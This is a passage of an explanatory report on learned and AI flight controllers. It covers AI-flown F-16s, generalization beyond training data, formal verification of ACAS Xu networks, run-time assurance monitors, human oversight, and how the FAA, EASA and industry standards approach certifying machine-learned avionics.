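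The X-62A is one of a kind, but DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents, and eventually teams of aircraft, in combat beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of real war.

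### Drone racing

Learned controllers have also beaten human champions in drone racing, a sport with fixed rules. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues raced a small drone called Swift against three champions. Swift relied on its own camera and motion sensors and lacked the perfect information available in the simulated dogfights. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology also beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

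A race demands fast inner-loop control, because a drone that corrects its course a fraction of a second late may hit a gate. But Swift had trained for the course, and its only goal was to finish quickly. Its vision system relied on the surroundings looking as they had during training, so a change in lighting could disrupt it. The human pilots handled such changes better and could often keep flying after a crash, which Swift had not trained to do.

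### Learning to advise a pilot

The air-taxi copilot described earlier comes closer to outer-loop judgement, because it has to respond when sensors disagree about the aircraft's position. Ganeriwala and colleagues divided these disagreements into four ranges. The copilot never alerts the pilot in the normal range and always does in the most serious. In the two ranges between, it learns from the pilot's answers, becoming more likely to give similar alerts after the pilot agrees with one and less likely after the pilot rejects one. If the pilot does not answer within five seconds, the copilot can switch to another sensor itself.

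The copilot therefore learns which disagreements this pilot wants to be alerted to, not which sensor is right. A pilot who kept rejecting correct alerts would train it to stop giving them. The two fixed ranges limit the damage, and the pilot still makes the final decision. But the designers had listed the fault used in their main scenario, so simulations of it are weak evidence of how the copilot would respond to an unlisted failure.

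When the researchers checked a formal model of the design, they also found that if the pilot did not respond, an unreliable sensor could stay in use while a reliable one was available. They had written the requirement assuming that pilots would respond.

Language models could take on much more of this work by reading the fault messages, checklist and weather reports together, suggesting a cause and comparing airports. Their advice is harder to test than a roll-rate controller, because no instrument measures the error in a diagnosis.

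Famous accidents make poor test questions for a language model because its training text probably includes the investigation reports. If it suggests steering United 232 with the throttles, it may only be repeating what the crew did. A better test would give crews and the model the same invented failures in a simulator, with the same readings and the same time to respond. Graders should separately count wrong diagnoses, unsafe actions and missed chances to get another reading. In the fire-alarm example, a model that always shut the engine down would sometimes be right by chance.

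### Outside the training range

A learned controller can be badly wrong in conditions unlike those in its training. A frozen policy returns an action for every input, and unless designers add a separate check, its output doesn't show whether the training included anything similar.

Here is a small invented example. A network has to decide which of two engines is failing, using x, the scaled difference between their vibration readings. It calculates the probability that the left engine is at fault as

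p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In all the training examples, x was between −2 and 2, so the probabilities ranged from 12 to 88 per cent. Then a vibration sensor breaks and x jumps to 10. The network now gives a probability of 99.995 per cent that the left engine is failing, although both engines are healthy. Its probabilities are most extreme when x is far outside the range of the training examples. Its designers also gave it only two possible outputs, so it can't indicate that neither engine is failing.

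Designers can train a controller on a wider range of simulated conditions. The controller in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), for example, trained on an aircraft model whose dynamics varied at random. This should help if the real aircraft differs somewhat from the simulated one.

Training that covers each kind of variation fairly well can leave most combinations uncovered. Suppose ten independent numbers describe the aircraft's condition, and training covers 90 per cent of the possible values of each. It then covers only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the combinations. Covering 95 per cent of each raises this to about 60 per cent. A failure not included in training might also change an eleventh number that the simulator does not include.

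A controller may still work well outside its training range, so these percentages are not failure rates. But passing every test inside the range doesn't show how far outside it the controller will keep working. Engineers can find that limit only by testing outside the range.

### Whether wide training works better than written rules

Written rules have the same weakness. For example, nobody had planned for the pattern of false readings that pitched Qantas 72 down. If a learned controller had been trained on millions of random sensor faults, that pattern might well have been among them by chance. The controller might also respond sensibly to conditions between those it was trained on, whereas a written procedure may not cover them at all.

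Several simulation studies give this argument some support. Dally and van Kampen (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, argue that engineers can't realistically design a separate controller for every unexpected failure. They trained a single controller for a simulated Citation jet, and it withstood several types of failure. But they assumed ideal sensors, so their results do not cover ambiguous or false readings.

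In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Gavra and van Kampen used a method that trains a population of controllers. It tracked commands better than an advanced reinforcement-learning controller in nine out of ten cases. Both controllers were learned, so the comparison can't show whether either would outperform one that follows written rules.

A controller that learns in flight might handle conditions that its training missed. *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft*, an earlier Delft simulation study, reports that a controller with no prior training learned to fly the Citation and could handle conditions it had not encountered. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026) notes that controllers trained only in advance often can't adapt once in use, and proposes starting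 with a trained policy and letting a second part of the controller adjust it in flight.

Such a combination is promising because it can adjust where a frozen policy might fail, but its adjustments could be in the wrong direction, as they were in the two Citation trials with the reversed sign. Designers can limit how far the adaptive part may move the controls, but a tight limit might also stop it from correcting a severe failure.

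The dogfights also provide support, because Heron's program beat a human pilot it had not trained against, including in the fight where the pilot changed tactics. But only the opponent was new, since the aircraft, weapons and scoring were the same as in training.

A more direct test would withhold some failures from training. One team could train a controller on half of a list of failures, while a separate team chose the other half and kept it secret. Both teams would then test the learned controller and a conventional one on the withheld failures. If the learned controller did clearly better, that would be good evidence that wide training generalizes further than written rules, at least in the inner loop. To test outer-loop judgement, the withheld cases would have to include problems like the fuel leak on Qantas 32, where following the standard procedure would have been a mistake.

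## Proof, run-time monitoring and approval of learned controllers

A controller that passed a test on withheld failures would still need approval from a regulator, and regulators want evidence of how developers built aircraft software as well as test results. The main standard for ordinary software is DO-178C. Under it, engineers write down everything the program must do, write code for each requirement, and test that the code meets it. An auditor can then trace any requirement to the code that implements it, and any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

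### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

A learned controller breaks this chain in the middle. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that its behaviour comes from data instead of written requirements, and that nobody can read a network's weights well enough to link any of them to a requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that regulators therefore have to assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software.

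Code coverage, a standard check on testing, also stops being useful for neural networks. Testers of ordinary code measure how much of it their tests have run. If no test enters a program's branch for icing, either a test is missing or the branch does something nobody asked for. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that a network has been tested thoroughly.

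For some learned functions, developers can specify the required result. For example, a network that finds runways in camera images might have to find 999 out of 1,000 in stated weather and light, which developers can check with labelled images. The requirement for outer-loop judgement is closer to "act sensibly in an unforeseen event". Nobody has defined this in enough detail to test it, because any event listed in the requirement would no longer be unforeseen. Fisher and colleagues define a reliable autonomous system as one that makes good decisions in all situations, including rare ones in which it has to override a rule. They found that most existing standards cover autonomy and uncertainty little or not at all.

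Data can't easily fill the gap, because training or testing on examples requires the right answer for each one. Only a few dozen flights like Qantas 32 are well documented, and even for those, experts worked out the right answer afterwards, with information the crew did not have.

Learning does not cause this last problem. A hand-written program for the same job could trace perfectly to its requirements and still have no requirement covering what happens.

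### Three billion hours

If inspecting the design is so difficult, a developer might prefer to fly the controller until its record speaks for itself. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in N hours is

e^(−λN)

Testers who see no failures can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

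λ = ln(20) / N ≈ 3 / N

So a clean record of N hours shows only that the rate is below about 3/N. The next table applies this to the certification limits, for a test fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Limit per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for the test fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 100 years |
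| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Strictly, any significant change to the software would mean starting again, because the earlier hours were accumulated on a different controller.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. No manufacturer flies 3 billion hours before selling an airliner. Regulators accept development assurance instead, but development assurance is poorly suited to learned controllers.

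Simulation can supply the flight hours. If 10,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times its real speed, they complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result applies only to the simulated world. Suppose the simulator leaves out an event that happens once in 10 million hours of real flight, and the controller crashes the aircraft every time it happens. The simulation would record no crashes, but the true accident rate from that event alone would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit.

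### What a proof about ACAS Xu covers

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those that nobody tests. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Its engineers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, replaced rules designed around scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

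The table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an avionics computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up about three megabytes, to imitate an early version of it. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (ρ), its direction (θ), its heading relative to the drone's own (ψ), and the two speeds. The network scores each of the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

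In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a method for proving statements about such networks. One of the properties they checked concerns an aircraft straight ahead and coming closer. In their notation, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it reads roughly:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

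There are infinitely many inputs in that range, so testing can't settle the question, but a proof can because these networks are built from simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This function, max(0, x), is a straight line on either side of zero.

A network with two such units shows how this helps. Let its output be

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

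and suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. If x is at most 0, both units output zero and y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is active and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is above 1, both are active and y is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. Three cases cover every possible input.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, so in principle there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues proved the property above for all 42 networks on which they checked it. For some other properties Reluplex ran out of time, and for others it found a counterexample. In one counterexample, the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network should have advised continuing the turn or no turn, but for at least one input it advised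 something else. Engineers can inspect the exact input that failed and retrain the network.

Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. The proof shows that the network will not call this situation clear, but not that the drone will have turned away in time.

To find out whether the networks prevent collisions, researchers have to analyse them together with the moving aircraft. Bak and Tran did this for the same networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight, they found situations in which the two collided. The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered only individual advisories, and avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them.

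Newer tools are much faster than Reluplex, which took hours to answer some questions about ACAS Xu. Tools such as α,β-CROWN calculate bounds on a network's output for a whole range of inputs, and divide the range only where the bounds are too loose to decide. In an annual competition that began in 2020, tools get about two minutes for each ACAS Xu question, and the leading ones now answer nearly all of them. The same tools have proved limited properties of image networks with millions of weights, usually that a very small change to one picture cannot change the network's answer. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine-learning functions with confidence, and names flight control and collision avoidance among the promising uses.

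Part of that uncertainty is whether the proof describes the software that runs on the aircraft. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that a verified network can still give a forbidden answer, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and real computers round numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues raise the related concern that moving a network from the powerful computers used to train it to much smaller avionics hardware can introduce subtle differences.

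For outer-loop judgement, the main obstacle is probably identifying all the properties a controller must satisfy, rather than the tools for checking them. Engineers can write some useful ones, such as "never choose a runway shorter than the landing distance" or "never shut down the only engine that is producing thrust". The second would have applied on TransAsia 235. But a controller could satisfy every property on the list and still pump fuel into a leaking wing, because nobody had thought to include a property that forbids it.

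### A monitor, a switching rule and a backup

Run-time assurance is designed to make any mistakes by the learned controller harmless. A simple program, the monitor, checks the aircraft's state many times a second. When the state gets close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified by ordinary methods. Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with a human pilot in place of the untrusted controller. The standards body ASTM has published a practice, F3269, for building such systems.

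Suppose a learned controller flies a cargo aircraft that must stay at least 1,000 feet above the ground. All the figures here are invented. The backup can only level off, and it slows a descent by 10 feet per second every second. It takes effect up to one second after the last check the aircraft passed.

The aircraft is descending at w feet per second. The engineers can't trust the learned controller during that last second, so they assume the worst, that it steepens the descent as hard as the aircraft allows, also by 10 feet per second. The aircraft then loses w + 5 feet before the backup acts, and is descending at w + 10 when it does. The height it needs is

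D(w) = (w + 5) + (w + 10)² / 20

where the second term is the stopping distance. The switching rule is to hand over to the backup as soon as

h − 1,000 ≤ D(w)

where h is the height above the ground.

| Descent rate | Height needed to level off, D | Height at which the monitor switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet a minute | 57 feet | 1,057 feet |
| 3,000 feet a minute | 235 feet | 1,235 feet |
| 6,000 feet a minute | 710 feet | 1,710 feet |

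The check guarantees that the aircraft never goes below 1,000 feet, whatever the network has learned. Each time the aircraft passes, it has enough height to level off even if the network gives the worst possible commands until the next check. The engineers therefore don't need to examine the network's weights. They do need a rule for handing control back to the network, for example only when there are 200 feet to spare, because otherwise control may switch back and forth at the boundary.

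The delay matters because, without the allowance for the last second, the calculated stopping distance at 3,000 feet a minute would be 125 feet instead of 235, and the aircraft could descend 110 feet below the floor. NASA's neural-network F-15 overshot its limit for a similar reason.

Every step of the argument depends on an assumption about the world. If the altimeter reads 100 feet too high, the floor is really at 900 feet. If the engine has failed, the aircraft can level off for a while but can't stay level. If the elevator has lost half its effect, the stopping distance doubles. The guarantee covers only hazards that the monitor can sense and the backup can escape.

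A height monitor would not detect a problem if a controller was flying steadily, at a safe height, towards an airport that was about to close. Designers could add a second monitor that diverts the aeroplane when its remaining fuel is nearly down to the amount needed to reach the nearest open airport, plus a reserve. This simple outer-loop monitor would probably be useful, but it would fail if the fuel gauge was wrong, as on Tuninter 1153, or if the backup's airport closed as well. A ground vehicle can often stop when in doubt, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, so a backup for the outer loop has to make some of the decisions that people doubted the learned controller could make.

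A monitor can also prevent the right action. One that allowed an aircraft below 1,000 feet only on the approach to a listed runway would have resisted the ditching in the Hudson. Designers can add an exception for landing on a river after both engines fail, but they know to add it only because this has already happened.

The arrangement reduces what the developers have to show about the network. If the learned controller heads for the limit once in 1,000 hours, and breaking the limit would be catastrophic, then the monitor and backup together must fail no more than once in a million such occasions. Testing alone would need about 3 million successful rescues to show this. But the monitor in the example is one line of arithmetic, so engineers can analyse it instead, as long as it doesn't share a sensor or a power supply with the things it guards against.

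### A person as the check

The remaining option is to let the learned system advise and have a pilot decide. Most developers hope to get their first approvals this way. The protection it gives depends on what the pilot can check and how much time the pilot has.

The avionics company Collins Aerospace has developed a compact neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed far more computing. Pilots are a good check on this network because they have minutes to think, can compare the recommendation with the flight plan, and need an air traffic controller's clearance before climbing. If a bad recommendation gets through, the flight will probably just burn more fuel. None of this is true of a network that shows the pilot which engine has failed just after take-off.

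EASA (2026) warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The question is justified, because pilots in a simulator readily acted on a false engine-fire alert.

Making a system more reliable can lead pilots to check its recommendations less carefully. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 times and pilots catch nine out of ten of these, so one in 10,000 gets through. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable and pilots stop checking it, one in 10,000 still gets through, and the pilots lose their practice. A real catch rate would probably fall less far, but a safety case that holds it constant while the system improves is too optimistic.

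Formal proofs have to make assumptions about people as well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mathematically modelled their air-taxi copilot and its pilot, and proved that the pair met a set of safety requirements. The proof had to include "guarantees" for the pilot, for example that the pilot answers a message about an unreliable sensor. They acknowledge that nobody can place requirements on a person in the ordinary sense. Simulator tests can show whether pilots usually behave as the model assumes, and the display can enforce some of these assumptions, for instance by greying out the abort-landing command when the aircraft isn't landing.

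One of the proved properties is that the aircraft keeps using the active sensor if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. This protects the pilot's authority, but it also ensures that the aircraft keeps using a bad sensor when the pilot is wrong.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

No regulator has published a complete set of rules for learned controllers. In the United States, the FAA started with individual projects. In its roadmap, it tells developers to work within the existing safety rules except where these prove inadequate, to begin with low-risk functions, and to treat AI as "an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The FAA says a system containing AI can do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot, because it can't be accountable. As automation takes over a pilot's tasks, responsibility for them moves to the system's designer.

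The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A developer can assure a fixed version before it flies. The developer may also record data in service and train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again, according to a passage of the roadmap that Unmanned Airspace quotes. The X-62A's engineers retrained their agents daily, which they could not have done under civil rules.

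Nobody can assess each version of a system that learns in flight, because there may be a new one every second. Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, according to the roadmap text in JDA Solutions' *FAA's ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports the FAA's worry that such a system may adapt in a way that makes it worse. The Citation controller did this when it learned its sign backwards. The FAA will therefore approve fixed models first.

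Collins's altitude network was the trial case. The function has development assurance level D, which is for software whose errors could have only minor effects. Levels A, B and C are for catastrophic, hazardous and major effects. Collins described the network, its training data, its test results and the conditions in which it should operate. The company and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses when its existing guidance does not fit a project. The FAA made no allowance for the network being a small part of a larger system.

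### EASA's levels and the draft industry standard

EASA instead began with general guidance, which sorts AI by the part people play. At Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, it may decide and act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it works with limited or no human intervention. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote an EASA statement that it will initially accept only applications that have no learned components at assurance levels A or B. They add that developers must have trained the learned components before use, by supervised learning (from examples with known answers).

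These conditions exclude almost every learned controller in the previous section. The dogfighting agents and Swift were trained by reinforcement learning, and the Citation controller learned in flight.

In November 2025, EASA published proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. A second proposal is meant to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace. In September 2026, the agency was still moving towards these more specific requirements (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The AI Act leaves civil aviation largely to such sector rules, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2028.

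In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds the harder cases of reinforcement learning and Level 3, including operations in which the human may be "not present" (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The change in scope is important, but the paper is draft guidance and doesn't approve any such system for service.

The actual applications are more modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first certified AI systems to be ones that warn crews they may run off the end of a runway, followed by ones that detect traffic.

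American and European companies, with regulators taking part, are writing a joint standard that SAE International calls ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324. It adds a stage for data, training and checking the trained model, after which the existing software and hardware standards apply. Its first edition covers only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a separate study of reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

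The FAA's own reservation about the draft is that it concentrates more on the development process than on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to measure properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. A careful process doesn't yield a failure rate, and because of the 3/N limit, measurements of the product fall well short of demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹. A developer aiming for level A would presumably need both kinds of evidence, as well as a proof or a monitor.

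### Merlin and machine-learned speech processing

The project closest to replacing a pilot's work under civil rules may be in New Zealand. Merlin, an American company, is developing a system to fly an aircraft from take-off to touchdown. Its flight-control computer directs the flight path. Its automated communication system uses machine learning to interpret air traffic controllers' spoken instructions and generates replies, and it can turn an instruction about heading, altitude or speed into a command for the flight-control computer.

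In August 2026, Merlin (2026) announced that it had agreed with New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority on how to certify the language processing and what evidence this will require. Both parts had also reached the third of the authority's software reviews, which examines whether developers have tested the software against its requirements. The FAA is taking part so it can consider approving the system in the United States. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) makes clear that these steps are not final certification.

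Speech recognition is a sensible place to start because the requirement is fairly easy to write. If a controller says "descend to four thousand", there is a right answer, and developers can collect thousands of correctly labelled recordings. Aviation also already has a check, since pilots repeat instructions and controllers listen for mistakes. If the system mishears "four thousand" as "five thousand" and repeats "five thousand", the controller has a chance to correct it.

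However, a pilot sometimes has to refuse an instruction because it would lead into a storm or require a climb the aircraft can no longer make. A network can transcribe every word of an instruction correctly without helping to decide whether to refuse it.

| Approach | Status in December 2026 | Learned functions it admits | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, with agreements for individual projects | Low-risk functions first, such as altitude advice at level D | Not in the first approvals |
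| EASA | Specifications proposed; guidance on Level 3 in draft | Assistance and supervised automation, initially below levels A and B | No, training must come first |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Levels C and D | No, the developer fixes the model before installing it |
| Merlin in New Zealand | Evidence agreed, not certified | Interpreting controllers' speech | Not stated in Merlin's announcement |

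A learned controller that made the final choice of where to land, with no pilot to overrule it, would fit none of these. A wrong choice could kill everyone on board, so the controller would normally be assigned level A. Developers might use run-time assurance to argue for a lower level, but EASA will not lower a learned component's level just because it is part of a larger system. The developers would have to show that the monitor and backup catch the controller's dangerous choices.

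### Whether deterministic controllers are easier to certify

Some AI systems are deterministic, although engineers often contrast the two when they say that regulators will find deterministic systems easier to approve than AI. EUROCAE's working group describes AI software as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", while Bezzecchi and colleagues maintain that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". The second description is more accurate for a network with frozen weights.

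Determinism helps with testing and with investigating failures. It means that each combination of inputs has to be tested only once, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations. If each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network could take 1,000 values, there would be 10¹⁵ combinations, and a computer that tried a million every second would need about 32 years.

A conventional autopilot is easier to certify mostly because people wrote its rules and kept them fairly short. Auditors can read the rules, trace them and see which ones the tests have missed. A frozen network is just as repeatable but has none of these advantages. An adaptive controller with a short, readable rule for changing its gains has some of them, even though its behaviour may change from day to day.

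The claim is right about hand-written inner-loop controllers, where engineers know what the controller should do and can write nearly all of it down. It is much weaker for outer-loop judgement. The software on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX was deterministic and followed its written rules, but in both cases the rules were incomplete. Traceability could not reveal what was missing, because it checks whether the code matches the requirements, not whether the requirements cover what happens in flight.

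A written procedure for choosing an airport would get through today's approval process far more easily than a network trained for the same job. But if the procedure had no step for checking whether the runway was closed, it would choose the closed runway every time the same conditions came up, and still pass every test its requirements called for.
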